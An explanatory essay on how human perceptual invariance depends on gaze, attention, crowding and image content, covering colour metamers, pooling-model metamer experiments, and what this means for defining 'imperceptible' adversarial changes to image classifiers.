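# How human perceptual invariance varies with gaze, attention and task, and what models should match

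## What does it mean for a change to an image to make no difference to a person?

A perceptual invariance is a kind of change to a stimulus that leaves a person's perception of it, or their judgement about it, the same. A sheet of paper looks white at noon and at dusk, and a friend stays recognisable after a haircut. Vision scientists have long studied invariances because the changes that people miss help show which information human vision discards. Computer scientists have also had reason to study them since about 2013, because an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "golden retriever" to a photograph, can switch labels after a change that a person would ignore. Many researchers want the classifier's label to stay the same wherever a person's would. That aim assumes a settled list of changes that people ignore, but "ignore" covers several quite different situations.

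### Three changes to one photograph

Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn, filling a wide screen, and a viewer who keeps looking at the dog's nose.

Suppose an editor scrambles the blades of grass near the edge of a photograph but keeps the overall brightness and coarseness of the grass. If the scrambling is mild enough, a viewer cannot tell the edited photograph from the original, and over many trials would guess which is which correctly about half the time. Vision scientists call such a pair human metamers, meaning physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart under stated conditions.

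Now the editor leaves the grass alone and fades the dog's collar from red to blue over a quarter of a minute. A viewer may well miss the change, even though the collar is in plain view and the two colours are easy to tell apart side by side. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* (Frey, Koenig and colleagues, 2024) used videos in which a large central area changed colour over 16 seconds, and for most of that time participants could look wherever they liked. People rarely notice such a change, although it is obvious when it happens quickly. People also miss changes away from a screen. *The hazards of perception* (2019) describes an experiment in which workmen carried a door between a pedestrian and a stranger who were talking, and a second person took the stranger's place behind the door. Only half of the pedestrians noticed.

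Finally, the editor mirrors the photograph so that the dog faces left instead of right. Anyone comparing the two versions notices the change at once, but if asked what animal each one shows, they would answer "a dog" both times.

Telling the viewer where to expect a change separates the grass from the collar. Once told, the viewer sees the collar change, but still can't see the grass change while looking at the nose. *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness* (2019) uses the same criterion to distinguish masking that hides a target even from someone who knows its location from change blindness, in which the viewer's awareness fails rather than their early vision.

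### Colour matching, the textbook case

The best understood human metamers are lights. In *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Isaac Newton, who noted that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the same colour as a single wavelength. A phone screen relies on this to display yellow, since it has only red, green and blue elements.

Daylight colour vision depends on three types of cone cell in the retina. *Design considerations for the enhancement of human color vision by breaking binocular redundancy* (2018) gives their main ranges as roughly 390–530 nanometres for the short-wavelength type, 400–670 for the medium and 400–700 for the long. Each type responds to the total energy it catches, weighted by its sensitivity at each wavelength. This response is a single number, which does not show which wavelengths contributed. The cones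 therefore reduce any light, however complicated its spectrum, to three numbers.

Let s be the list of energies in a light at N sampled wavelengths, and let L be the table of cone sensitivities, with N rows and three columns. The cone responses are Lᵀs. Two lights s₁ and s₂ match when Lᵀs₁ = Lᵀs₂, or equivalently when Lᵀ(s₁ − s₂) = 0. Sampling the spectrum every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 gives 31 numbers for each light, but the cone responses depend on only three weighted sums of them. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the light without affecting any cone, provided no wavelength's energy becomes negative. Later stages of the brain cannot recover the difference between two matching lights, because the cones respond identically to both.

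The theory predicts only which lights look identical. As Broderick and colleagues stress, it does not predict how easily a person will tell apart two lights that fail to match. Even in this cleanest example of human invariance, two lights that match for one person can differ for another, because cone sensitivities vary from person to person and so L does too. *Mapping Quantitative Observer Metamerism of Displays* (2023) works out the consequence for screens. Giving a particular person the cone responses that a reference observer gets from a display generally requires changing the display's red, green and blue values. Colour scientists handled the problem by convention. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination defined a "standard observer", an idealised average person whose matches serve as the reference.

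### Measuring whether people can tell two images apart

Nobody has a table like L for the whole of human vision, so for photographs researchers have to test people. Asking "Did you see a difference?" is a poor test, because the answer depends on both what people saw and how willing they are to say so. For example, a cautious person says no unless certain.

A forced-choice task avoids much of this problem. In each trial of an experiment by Broderick and colleagues, observers saw an image for 200 milliseconds, a grey screen for 500, and then a second image for 200. One half of the second image, left or right at random, differed from the first. Observers had unlimited time to say which half had changed. Someone who saw no difference could only guess and would perform at chance, 50% correct. The images were shown briefly to discourage eye movements, and the grey screen reduced the flicker that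 would reveal the change. But the grey screen also meant that observers had to remember the first image to compare it with the second, so failing to tell the images apart can partly reflect a failure of memory.

In outline, this resembles the flicker task psychologists use to study change blindness, where two versions of a scene alternate with blank screens in between. *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes* (2024) notes that people often need ten seconds or more to find the change. But they do find it, which they couldn't if the two versions were metamers under those conditions.

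Percent correct is awkward to compare across tasks, so researchers usually convert it into d′ ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory of how well an observer tells two stimuli apart. In this theory, the observer's internal evidence is noisy and varies from trial to trial around an average, which is higher when a signal is present. d′ is the distance between the averages with and without a signal, in units of the noise's standard deviation. When d′ is zero, the observer is at chance.

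For yes/no questions, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of hits (saying yes when something was there), F is the rate of false alarms (saying yes when nothing was), and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people judged the arms of a cross, and on one trial an unexpected object appeared for some of them. In one experiment, 71% of those shown the object said they had noticed something unusual, compared with about 7% of those shown no object. That gives a d′ of about 2.0. The formula for bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], gives 0.45, and a positive value means that people leaned towards "no" and so underreported the object.

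The same study shows how much the wording of the question matters. In its first experiment, 28.6% of participants said they noticed nothing when a red line appeared beside the cross. Nartker and colleagues then told these "non-noticers" that there had been a line and made them choose whether it was on the left or right. As a group, they did better than chance, with 63.6% choosing correctly (d′ = 0.51). Each participant had only one such trial, so the result could reflect a little information in everyone or a lot in a few.

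In a two-alternative forced-choice task with two intervals, the proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A d′ of 0 gives 50% correct, 1 gives 76% and 2 gives 92%. A threshold is the size of change at which d′ reaches a value the experimenter chooses. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* (2025), a study of depth perception, sets that value at 1 "for computational simplicity". Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, sets it at 2 in a model of contrast detection. Nothing in the observer changes abruptly at either value. If d′ grows in proportion to the physical change, as the depth study assumes, a change half the size of that study's threshold still yields about 64% correct.

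### Why "below threshold" is not the same as "identical"

Metamers that come from discarded information fall into separate classes. If light A produces the same three cone responses as light B, and B the same as C, then A and C must match too. Matching is transitive here because it consists in having equal cone responses. Broderick and colleagues likewise note that when vision maps several images to one internal representation, all of them are indistinguishable from one another.

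Two differences that are each below threshold can add up to one that is above it. Suppose three grey squares, A, B and C, are each slightly lighter than the last, with a d′ of 0.7 between neighbours. An observer comparing neighbours is right about 69% of the time, which is below the 76% criterion, so A and B count as the same, and so do B and C. But A and C have a d′ of 1.4 between them, so the observer is right 84% of the time and they count as different.

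Philosophers know this pattern from the sorites paradox, in which a row of colour patches runs from red to orange although each patch looks just like its neighbours. They disagree about whether the patches' *appearances* follow this pattern. Delia Graff (2001), in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, argues that nothing in experience establishes that looking the same is non-transitive, and that the usual arguments misunderstand what it means to have limited powers of discrimination. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, reply that those powers are finite and that unnoticeably small changes can add up to a noticeable one. Experimenters don't need to settle this dispute, because if they count every difference below a fixed d′ as "the same", transitivity fails whenever such differences add up to one above the threshold.

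An engineer could build a vision model that responds identically to the two images in every pair of true metamers. Requiring the same for every below-threshold pair would force the model to ignore differences that people can see. If people confuse A with B and B with C, the model would have to respond identically to A and C, even when people can tell those two apart. With enough small steps, it would have to respond identically to black and white. For below-threshold pairs, a model could only match people in degree, with small differences in response where people do slightly better than guessing.

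In practice the two cases are hard to separate. A d′ of 0.05 gives 51.4% correct, and an experimenter would need several thousand trials to distinguish that from guessing. Broderick and colleagues handle the problem by assumption, fitting their data with a curve that stays exactly at chance until the images differ by more than a critical amount and then rises.

### Gaze, attention and attack

Eccentricity is distance from the centre of gaze, measured in degrees of visual angle. A thumb at arm's length covers roughly two degrees. People see less fine detail as eccentricity grows, so vision scientists build "pooling models" that average image features over larger regions further from the centre of gaze. Nearby objects can also make an object harder to recognise, an effect called crowding.

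People can also attend to a place without moving their eyes there. In *Covert spatial attention is uniform across cardinal meridians despite differential adaptation*, Lee and Carrasco (2026) distinguish two kinds of this attention. Voluntary attention follows the person's goals, takes about 300 milliseconds to deploy and can last for many seconds. Involuntary attention reacts to something like a sudden flash, peaks at about 120 milliseconds and then fades. In their experiments both kinds raised d′ at the attended place and lowered it elsewhere.

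On the machine side, the central term is "adversarial example," which Szegedy and colleagues coined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for images altered to change a neural network's prediction. They found they could change the prediction arbitrarily by adding an "imperceptible" pattern to the image. They chose the pattern by searching for whatever would most increase the network's error, so it is not random noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) therefore describes such perturbations as small but "intentionally worst-case."

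Benchmarks set a rule for the largest change an attacker may make to an image, called the perturbation budget and written ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers, sets it at 4/255 for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each colour value in a pixel runs from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by at most four steps. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper bound, because a better attack could only lower it. Swin-L, one of the networks examined in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), correctly labels 79.7% of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs when they are unaltered and 62.3% under attack.

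The budget is supposed to keep the change small enough to make no difference to a person, but accounts vary on what that means. "Imperceptible" suggests that nobody can tell the images apart. Croce and colleagues say only that the correct label should stay the same, which would be true of the mirrored dog. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, combines the two when it describes a typical attack on an image classifier, in which the human cannot observe the change and still recognises the original class.

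None of these specifies the viewing condition, which includes where the observer looks, what they attend to, how long they see the image and what they are asked. If the viewer of the dog photograph glances at the edge of the lawn, the scrambled grass becomes obvious. If they are given a hint about the collar, they notice its colour fading. If they are asked which way the dog is facing, they give a different answer for the mirrored picture. A careful observer who looks directly at the image with no time limit and attends to the question asked would catch much of what the first viewer missed, even though both have normal eyesight. If human answers change with the viewing condition, which answer should a model reproduce?

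## How does where a person looks change what they can tell apart?

The scrambled grass at the edge of the dog photograph goes unnoticed only while the viewer looks at the dog's nose. Researchers use pooling models to measure how coarsely the grass can be scrambled, and how close to the nose the scrambling can begin, before the viewer notices. These models are based on the idea that people see less detail away from the centre of gaze, and researchers use them to generate images for observers to compare.

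### From a photograph to a list of averages

The most common kind of pooling model first filters the image. A filter is a small pattern, such as a light stripe beside a dark one. The computer slides it across the image and maps how well each spot matches. Broderick and colleagues used filters in four orientations and six sizes, which gives 24 maps of each photograph. One map shows where there are fine vertical stripes, and another shows where there are broad diagonal ones.

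The second step computes a statistic from these maps, often spectral energy, which is roughly the square of the filter's response. Energy measures how much contrast an area has at a given orientation and size, but not exactly where the light and dark stripes fall.

The third step averages the statistic over windows that cover the visual field. If f(x) is the energy at pixel x, and wₖ(x) is the weight that window k gives to that pixel, then the model's output for that window is

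mₖ = Σₓ wₖ(x) f(x)

The model keeps these averages and discards everything else. The windows overlap, and they grow in proportion to their distance from the centre of gaze:

window diameter = s × eccentricity

The number s is the scaling parameter. With s = 0.1, a window is 1° across at 10° from the centre of gaze and 2° across at 20°. (The windows are actually about twice as long as they are wide, with the long side pointing towards the centre of gaze. The diameter refers to the long side.)

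The information lost in averaging depends on which statistic is averaged. A flat grey patch and a fine black-and-white checkerboard can have the same average luminance, so a model that pools only luminance gives the same output for both. An energy model gives different outputs because their energies are very different. In *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz (2020) describes a model with richer statistics, which she developed with Balas and Nakano. It multiplies pairs of filter maps point by point before averaging. The products show which features tend to occur together, such as vertical edges next to horizontal ones in a brick wall. These texture-like statistics can distinguish a brick wall from a jumble of equally strong vertical and horizontal lines.

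### Building a metamer out of noise

Two different images with the same averages in every window are model metamers, meaning different stimuli that produce the same responses at a chosen stage of a model. To make one, researchers compute the averages for a photograph and for a second image, usually white noise, in which every pixel has a random brightness. They measure the mismatch between the two sets of averages as a sum of squared differences, then reduce it by gradient descent. The computer uses calculus to find whether to brighten or darken each pixel, changes all the pixels slightly, recomputes the averages and repeats.

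Broderick and colleagues ran up to 5,000 rounds of this for each luminance image and 15,000 for each energy image. With the smallest windows, a single image took 14 days. The results look strange when viewed directly. The luminance images keep the fine speckle of the noise they started from, because the model doesn't constrain it. The energy images look cloudy, with roughly the right contrast everywhere but few sharp contours. Every image matches the photograph pixel for pixel within half a degree of the intended centre of gaze. With the smallest windows, the match extends to about 3.3°, because any window closer in would be smaller than a pixel.

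Any pooling model can produce images that people can't tell from the original photograph if its windows are small enough. As the scaling s approaches zero, each window shrinks to a single pixel and the synthetic image becomes identical to the photograph. So finding metamers is not evidence for a particular model. The informative quantity is the critical scaling, the largest s at which people still can't tell the model's metamers apart. At larger values of s, the model discards information that people can see.

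### The 2011 measurements

Freeman and Simoncelli (2011), in *Metamers of the Ventral Stream*, measured critical scaling in four observers. On each trial, the observer kept looking at the centre of the screen and saw two synthetic images for 200 milliseconds each, with a half-second gap between them. The two images shared their averages but started from different noise samples. A second later, one of them appeared again, and the observer said which it was. For the texture-like statistics, Freeman and Simoncelli used four photographs and six values of s.

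To find the point at which performance first rises above chance, they fitted a curve with two parameters. In the form that Broderick and colleagues later used, it is

d′ = α(1 − s_c²/s²) when s is larger than s_c, and d′ = 0 otherwise

Here s_c is the critical scaling, and the gain, α, sets how fast and how far performance rises beyond that point. d′ is 17% of its maximum when the windows are 10% larger than the critical size, and 75% when they are twice the critical size. A d′ of 2 gives about 79% correct in this task, compared with 92% in a simple two-interval task, because an observer who has to match images has more to work out.

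The critical scaling was 0.48 for texture-like statistics and 0.26 for local spectral energy. Observers differed mainly in gain. Longer viewing and an attention cue raised the gain but did not detectably change the critical scaling.

Freeman and Simoncelli then compared these figures with recordings from monkeys. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field it responds to, and receptive fields also grow with eccentricity. From ten sets of measurements, they estimated the ratio of receptive field diameter to eccentricity at 0.21 in V1 (the first visual area of the cortex), 0.46 in V2 (the next area) and 0.84 in V4 (further along). The energy result was close to the V1 ratio, and the texture result was close to the V2 ratio. They proposed that the visual system loses the exact arrangement of peripheral texture in V2, and that later areas can't recover it.

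The result is attractive because it matches two statistics to two brain areas. But Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers* that observers had compared synthetic images only with each other, never with the original photographs.

### Comparing with the original

Broderick and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison, using the task described earlier, in which one half of the picture changes. Their eight observers were graduate students and postdocs from vision laboratories, including one of the authors. The greyscale images were 53.6° wide and 42.2° high, compared with a circle 26° across in the 2011 study. The images came from 20 photographs of buildings, animals, textures and other subjects. Each observer saw 15 of the 20 and completed 12,960 trials.

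When observers compared an original photograph with a synthetic image, the critical scaling was about 0.017 for the luminance model and 0.065 for the energy model. When they compared two synthetic images that had both started from white noise, the energy model's critical scaling rose to 0.252, close to the 0.26 that Freeman and Simoncelli found with the same kind of comparison. The luminance model has no value for this comparison because one observer, the author, performed at chance at every scaling, and the team did not test the others.

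The table converts these values into window diameters.

| Statistic | Images compared | Starting image | Observers | Critical scaling | Window at 10° | Window at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | original and synthetic | noise | 8 | 0.017 | 0.17° | 0.34° |
| Energy | original and synthetic | noise | 8 | 0.065 | 0.65° | 1.3° |
| Energy | original and synthetic | another photograph | 1 | 0.068 | 0.68° | 1.4° |
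| Energy | two synthetic | another photograph | 1 | 0.114 | 1.1° | 2.3° |
| Energy | two synthetic | noise | 8 | 0.252 | 2.5° | 5.0° |
| Texture-like (Freeman and Simoncelli) | two synthetic | noise | 4 | 0.48 | 4.8° | 9.6° |

At 10° from the centre of gaze, the window can be 0.17° or 4.8° across, depending on the statistic and the comparison. The smaller window is about eight pixels wide on the screen that Broderick and colleagues used, and the larger is slightly wider than two thumbs held side by side at arm's length.

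Critical scaling describes how a particular statistic relates to human vision, so it does not give a single window size for the eye. A luminance model leaves the speckle inside each window unconstrained, and people notice speckle easily, so the windows have to be tiny before observers stop seeing a difference. An energy model controls the amount of speckle, so its windows can be about four times as wide. The luminance figure therefore does not mean that people see everything at 10° down to a sixth of a degree.

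The content of the photograph affected the critical scaling less than one might expect, but it strongly affected performance above that scaling. When the pair included the original, observers could easily spot energy metamers of a New York street scene, because the model breaks up its long sharp edges. They never exceeded 60% correct with a photograph of a llama, because much of that picture already looks like cloud. Like the theory of colour matching, a pooling model predicts which images look identical but not how obvious a mismatch will be.

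### Why two synthetic images are so hard to tell apart

The estimated critical scaling was 0.065 when the original image was in the pair and 0.252 when both images were synthetic, a fourfold difference found with the same model and the same eight people. The 0.252 estimate is slightly below 0.27, the smallest scaling tested with two noise-started images, but the difference doesn't depend much on the fitted curve. At 0.27, average performance exceeded 90% when the original was in the pair, while the fitted curve puts it barely above chance for two synthetic images.

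Two screens of television static differ at nearly every pixel, yet nobody could say which was which after a short gap, while anyone could tell either from a photograph of a street. White noise looks so uniform that images made from it tend to resemble each other. As the windows grow and constrain the image less, each synthetic image differs more from the photograph, but the two synthetic images don't become visibly more different from each other. Broderick and colleagues leave open whether the difficulty of telling them apart arises early in vision or later, perhaps in memory.

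To check this explanation, they started the synthesis from other photographs instead of noise. When the observer compared two images made this way, the critical scaling fell from 0.252 to 0.114. The observer could see leftovers from the starting pictures, such as the lines between tiles in one corner or the remains of power lines in another. These leftovers didn't affect the energy model's averages, so the synthesis couldn't remove them. When the observer compared a synthesized image with the original, changing the starting image made almost no difference (0.068 against 0.065).

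Only one person did the experiments with photographs as starting images, and he was an author who knew the stimuli well. His critical scaling was average in the comparisons that everyone completed, though his gain was the highest. Broderick and colleagues expect the ordering to hold for other people but not the exact values. That seems reasonable for the large effect, since each point on his curves is based on 540 trials, but values such as 0.114 still come from one expert.

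At the critical scaling, *all* of the model's metamers must be human metamers, so a single pair that people can reliably distinguish rules out a scaling. For the energy model, 0.065 is therefore a better estimate than 0.252, which is too high. Even 0.065 is an upper bound, because someone might yet find a pair that people can distinguish at a smaller scaling. Robust accuracy is an upper bound for the same reason.

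During peer review, one reviewer asked to see results for images started from pink noise, which has less fine speckle than white noise and is closer to natural images in that respect. Broderick and colleagues replied that they had made some and found fewer visible artefacts, but had not tested them on observers. For their test, they wrote, "the more artifacts, the better", because a strict test needs images that differ as much as the model allows. By contrast, someone who wants to replace an image with one that takes fewer resources to produce, without viewers noticing, should start from pink noise and needs only one good metamer.

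The choice of comparison also changes the estimate of how much visual information people discard. The energy model describes an image with about 35 numbers per 100 pixels at a scaling of 0.065, but fewer than three at 0.252. Both counts overstate what the model needs, because the windows overlap and many of the numbers are redundant. Still, a researcher who relied on the noise-against-noise comparison would conclude that peripheral vision discards far more than it does.

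The case for assigning one statistic to V1 and another to V2 also looks much weaker than it did in 2011. The energy model's 0.26 matched receptive fields in V1, but 0.065 is less than a third of the V1 estimate. For texture-like statistics, Broderick and colleagues estimate about 0.2 for comparisons with an original, which is roughly three times the energy figure but well below the V2 estimate of 0.46. They no longer tie their two models to particular neurons. Pooling may still be the right general account of peripheral vision, and both studies are consistent with windows that grow with eccentricity.

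### Were the observers looking at the centre?

All of this assumes that people looked where the experimenters wanted them to. Freeman and Simoncelli tracked the eyes of two of their four observers and discarded trials in which gaze strayed more than 2° from the centre (5% of trials for one observer and 17% for the other). Broderick and colleagues did not track eye movements. The same reviewer objected that a 200-millisecond display leaves little time to move the eyes but doesn't ensure that they started in the right place. Broderick and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the final paper.

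If an observer's gaze slips 2° towards a spot that should be 10° away, the spot is then only 8° from the centre of gaze. With s = 0.065, the synthetic image has a 0.65° window there, but the largest tolerable window at 8° would be 0.52°. The observer is more likely to see the change, so such slips should lower the estimated critical scaling. The true value for steady gaze could be somewhat larger than 0.065.

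Stray glances can't easily explain the gap between the comparisons, though. The same trained observers did both, and their gaze would have had to wander much more when the original was on the screen. A grey bar 2° wide also covered the middle of every image, where a small slip would matter most. An eye-tracking experiment in *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies* (2023) supports the general decline. Observers kept their gaze on a fixed point while images appeared at various distances to its right. The further out the image was, the harder they found it to tell a natural texture from noise.

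### What happens when the eyes move

The arithmetic for a small slip of gaze also applies to a deliberate glance. An energy metamer made with s = 0.065 for someone looking at the centre of the picture has windows 1.3° across at 20° from the centre. If the viewer then looks at a point 1° from that spot, the largest window they would tolerate there is 0.065° across, so the window in the image is 20 times too big. In general, the effective scaling at any spot is the original scaling multiplied by the old eccentricity and divided by the new one.

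Even a small eye movement can push the scaling past the threshold. Moving 2° towards a spot 10° away raises the effective scaling there from 0.065 to 0.081. On the fitted curve, that takes d′ from zero to 36% of its maximum, and the 20-fold mismatch takes it to more than 99%. These figures are rough, because the curve comes from images in which the windows were too big everywhere, whereas a glance makes them too big on one side and smaller than necessary on the other, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt. Broderick and colleagues show examples in which a synthetic image looks just like the photograph when the viewer looks at a cross in the middle, but plainly distorted when the viewer looks at a marked box near the edge. The full set is searchable online in the Flatiron Institute's *Foveated Metamers Browser*.

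In their reply to the reviewers, Broderick and colleagues agreed that the pairs are metamers only under specific viewing conditions, and added that the same is true of colour. The cones' sensitivity to different wavelengths changes with eccentricity, so two lights that match at the centre of gaze may not match further out. The table L in the colour-matching equations therefore depends on both the person and where the light falls on the retina.

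Engineers who build virtual-reality displays already work with this limit through foveated rendering, in which the computer draws full detail only where the viewer is looking and fills in the periphery with an image that takes less computation. *Learning GAN-based Foveated Reconstruction to Recover Perceptually Important Image Features* (2021) notes that the resulting images are usually metamers of the full-quality picture for only one gaze location, so the system has to track the viewer's gaze and update the periphery as it moves. According to *Masking Judder in Foveated Rendering with Phase-Shifted Noise* (2026), earlier methods made a new metamer for every rendered frame but did nothing when the next frame wasn't ready, so movement could look jerky. Its method shifts the existing noise along with the estimated motion until a new frame arrives.

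A standard image classifier has no centre of gaze. Before anyone can require it to match the invariances of a person looking at the dog's nose, they must choose the nose as the point of gaze, and perhaps also give the network something like peripheral vision. Requiring only the invariances that hold wherever a person looks would avoid this choice, but it would exclude nearly all the scrambling in these experiments. A person could look directly at any part of a picture, and at the centre of gaze the pooling window shrinks to nothing, so the only remaining invariances come from the limits of the eye's optics and photoreceptors.

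People who are free to look around still miss things, as with the dog's collar. They can examine only one small area at a time, and to notice a change they have to remember what was there before.

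## How do surrounding objects and textures change what is seen?

A letter that is easy to read in peripheral vision can become unreadable when other letters appear next to it, even though the letter and its distance from the centre of gaze stay the same. Predicting which changes a person will miss therefore requires knowing what else is in the picture.

### A letter among other letters

Crowding occurs when neighbouring objects, called flankers, make an object harder to identify. The classic measurements come from an experiment Herman Bouma published in 1970, and *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded optotypes* (Coates, Ludowici and Chung, 2021) reanalyses them. Bouma's observers looked at a fixed point while a small lowercase letter appeared to the left or right of it for 200 milliseconds, either alone or with an x on each side.

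Suppose the letter is an *a*, 5° from the centre of gaze. Observers identified a lone letter at that distance about 80% of the time. With an x on each side and gaps of about 2.4°, they did just as well. When the gaps shrank to about 1.5°, they dropped below 60%. Bouma wanted the distance at which flankers stop having any effect, so he took the larger gap, which is roughly half of 5°. Similar results at other distances led to the rule of thumb now known as Bouma's law:

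critical spacing ≈ 0.5 × eccentricity

At 10° from the centre of gaze, the letter would need about 5° of clear space on each side. Leaning closer to the page doesn't help, because it enlarges the eccentricity and the gaps in the same proportion.

People can read a crowded letter when it appears alone in the same place, so poor acuity can't explain crowding. In *Challenges to pooling models of crowding*, Rosenholtz, Yu and Keshvari (2019) write that a person viewing a crowded string may see a letter in the wrong position, or see letter-like shapes that mix parts of several letters.

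The straight-line relation has held up better than the figure of one half. Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, found that a straight line explained 82% of the variation in their measurements. After adjusting for differences in method, they put the factor at 0.24 for letters to the right of the centre of gaze, and at 0.35 for Bouma's own data. Flankers on the line through the target and the centre of gaze interfere from nearly twice as far away as flankers at right angles to that line.

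The factor also depends on how large a drop in performance counts as interference. In the reanalysis by Coates and colleagues, it is between 0.15 and 0.3 if the critical spacing is where performance falls to 60% of its level without flankers, but between 0.6 and 0.7 if the cut-off is 90%. Stray glances can also distort the factor. At 5°, Kurzawski and colleagues found an average of 0.20 when they used an eye tracker to make sure people were looking at the centre, and 0.12 in another group whose gaze nobody checked.

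### Noise that looks striped

In *Crowding Changes Appearance*, Greenwood, Bex and Dakin (2010) tested whether crowding changes how an object looks. Failure to name a crowded letter doesn't settle this, because a person might see every letter correctly but lose track of which one was in the middle. They showed a patch of visual noise, with no dominant orientation, 15° above the point where the viewer was looking, and put four striped patches around it. The noise then appears striped too, with the same tilt as its neighbours.

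Greenwood and his co-authors established this by testing which changes people noticed. Halfway through some one-second trials, real stripes replaced the noise. All the patches flickered, and the swap happened when they had faded to grey, so no flash revealed it. The three observers, two of them authors, rarely noticed the swap when the new stripes had the same tilt as the flankers, but easily noticed it when the tilt was different. They also reported a change when only the flankers rotated and the noise stayed the same.

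The experimenters sometimes rotated the flankers at the moment of the swap, so that they always matched the new stripes. Observers still noticed the new stripes whenever their tilt differed from the flankers' original tilt, which the noise had seemed to share. This suggests that the flankers weren't simply suppressing stripes that resembled them, since suppression would have hidden the new stripes at every tilt. Crowded noise also produced an aftereffect. Staring at tilted stripes makes later stripes appear to tilt the other way, by up to about 10° in this experiment, and staring at the crowded noise shifted their apparent tilt by up to about 5°.

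Anderson, Dakin and colleagues (2012), in *The Neural Correlates of Crowding-Induced Changes in Appearance*, repeated the swap with ten people, who detected it 24% of the time when the new stripes matched the flankers and 87% of the time when the stripes were at right angles to them. Participants also reported a change on 15% of trials with no swap. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for matching stripes and 2.2 for stripes at right angles. The noise favours neither tilt, so the two swaps change the pixels by about the same amount. The difference in detection would probably be smaller in the general population, because the researchers chose these ten from a group of fourteen for being strongly affected by crowding.

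### Why a lawn hides more than a street

If peripheral vision turned everything in a photograph, including objects and edges, into texture, using windows of fixed size, the critical scaling for a good texture model should be about the same for every photograph. Wallis and colleagues tested this in 2019 with ten "scene-like" photographs, with content such as faces, text and buildings, and ten "texture-like" ones, with large areas of material such as grass, gravel or fur. They made synthetic versions of the photographs with Freeman and Simoncelli's texture model.

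On each trial, observers saw three images for 200 milliseconds each. Two were identical, and the observer had to pick the odd one out, so chance performance was 33%. An eye tracker ended any trial in which gaze moved more than 1.5° from the centre. When the comparison included the original photograph, the critical scaling was 0.22 for scene-like images and 0.36 for texture-like ones. At 10° from the centre of gaze, these values allow windows 2.2° across in a street scene and 3.6° across in a lawn.

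The figure of 0.22 is an extrapolation. The smallest scaling the team could produce was 0.25, which took about 35 hours per image, and people could still tell those versions of the scene-like photographs from the originals. The synthesis also matched the scene-like photographs less closely, but leaving out the four worst matches barely changed the result (0.24 against 0.36).

Broderick and colleagues used simpler statistics and many more trials per photograph, and found that content mainly affected performance above the critical scaling. In the study by Wallis and colleagues, observers typically saw each photograph only four times at each scaling, which is too few to tell whether a given photograph has a low threshold or performance just rises steeply above it. Either way, the same window size can produce an obvious distortion in one photograph and an invisible one in another.

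The team had also chosen its 20 photographs partly by how easy or hard they were in a pilot experiment, so the selection itself produced some of the difference. A second experiment avoided this. One author marked scene-like or texture-like regions, centred 6° from the middle, in 389 new photographs, and five other people agreed with 89% of the labels on average. The team replaced a circular patch in each region with synthetic texture based on the patch's own statistics. Four observers, including two authors, then judged which of two images contained the altered patch.

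Observers readily detected patches with a radius of 3.4° or more in scene-like regions, but in texture-like regions they stayed close to chance even at 4.9°. A patch with the larger radius is about as wide as a fist at arm's length and comes within roughly 1° of the centre of gaze. This experiment did not track eye movements, but stray glances towards the patch should have made it easier to spot.

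Wallis and colleagues also demonstrate that content can override eccentricity. They scrambled two parts of a street photograph, a sign reading "China Lane" in the upper left and some brickwork in the middle. To someone looking straight at the bricks, the damage there is easy to miss, while the damage to the sign is obvious. One possible reason is that the scrambling breaks up the junctions where edges meet. Among the 20 photographs in the first experiment, those with more junctions tended to have lower critical scalings, but the team looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

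### Equal pixel error, unequal visibility

Mahncke, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues (2025), in *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff*, found the same dependence on content with a different kind of change. An Eidolon distortion moves an image's pixels according to a smooth random pattern. Its "reach" setting controls how far the pixels move, and its "grain" setting controls how coarse the pattern is. A fine grain breaks up edges, while a coarse grain bends them, as wavy glass does.

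Twenty-six people picked the odd image out of three, each centred 6.4° to the right of where they were looking. An algorithm had sorted the photographs into scenes and textures by the strength and density of their edges, which made the sorting less subjective than in the 2019 experiments. At every grain of distortion, people needed a stronger distortion to notice it in a texture than in a scene.

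That difference doesn't by itself rule out a fixed limit on pixel error. A given displacement changes pixel values less in a texture than in a scene, presumably because a pixel moved within a lawn usually lands among similar greens. The effect of grain is stronger evidence against such a limit, because fine and coarse distortions of the same reach had the same mean squared error (the average squared change in pixel value), yet people found the coarse ones harder to see.

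### When more clutter helps

Cases where adding flankers makes a target easier to see are especially hard to explain with fixed pooling windows. A vernier is a pair of vertical bars, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset, and the observer has to say which way it is offset. *The Irreducibility of Vision* describes how drawing a square around a vernier in the right periphery makes this task much harder, as one would expect from crowding. Adding three more squares on each side brings performance almost back to where it was without any squares.

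Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019) call this uncrowding in *Beyond Bouma's window*. The row of seven squares extends about 8.5° to either side of the vernier, yet the whole row affects how well people judge an offset of less than 0.06°. With fixed windows, extra squares inside a window add more irrelevant lines to its averages, and squares outside the window don't affect those averages.

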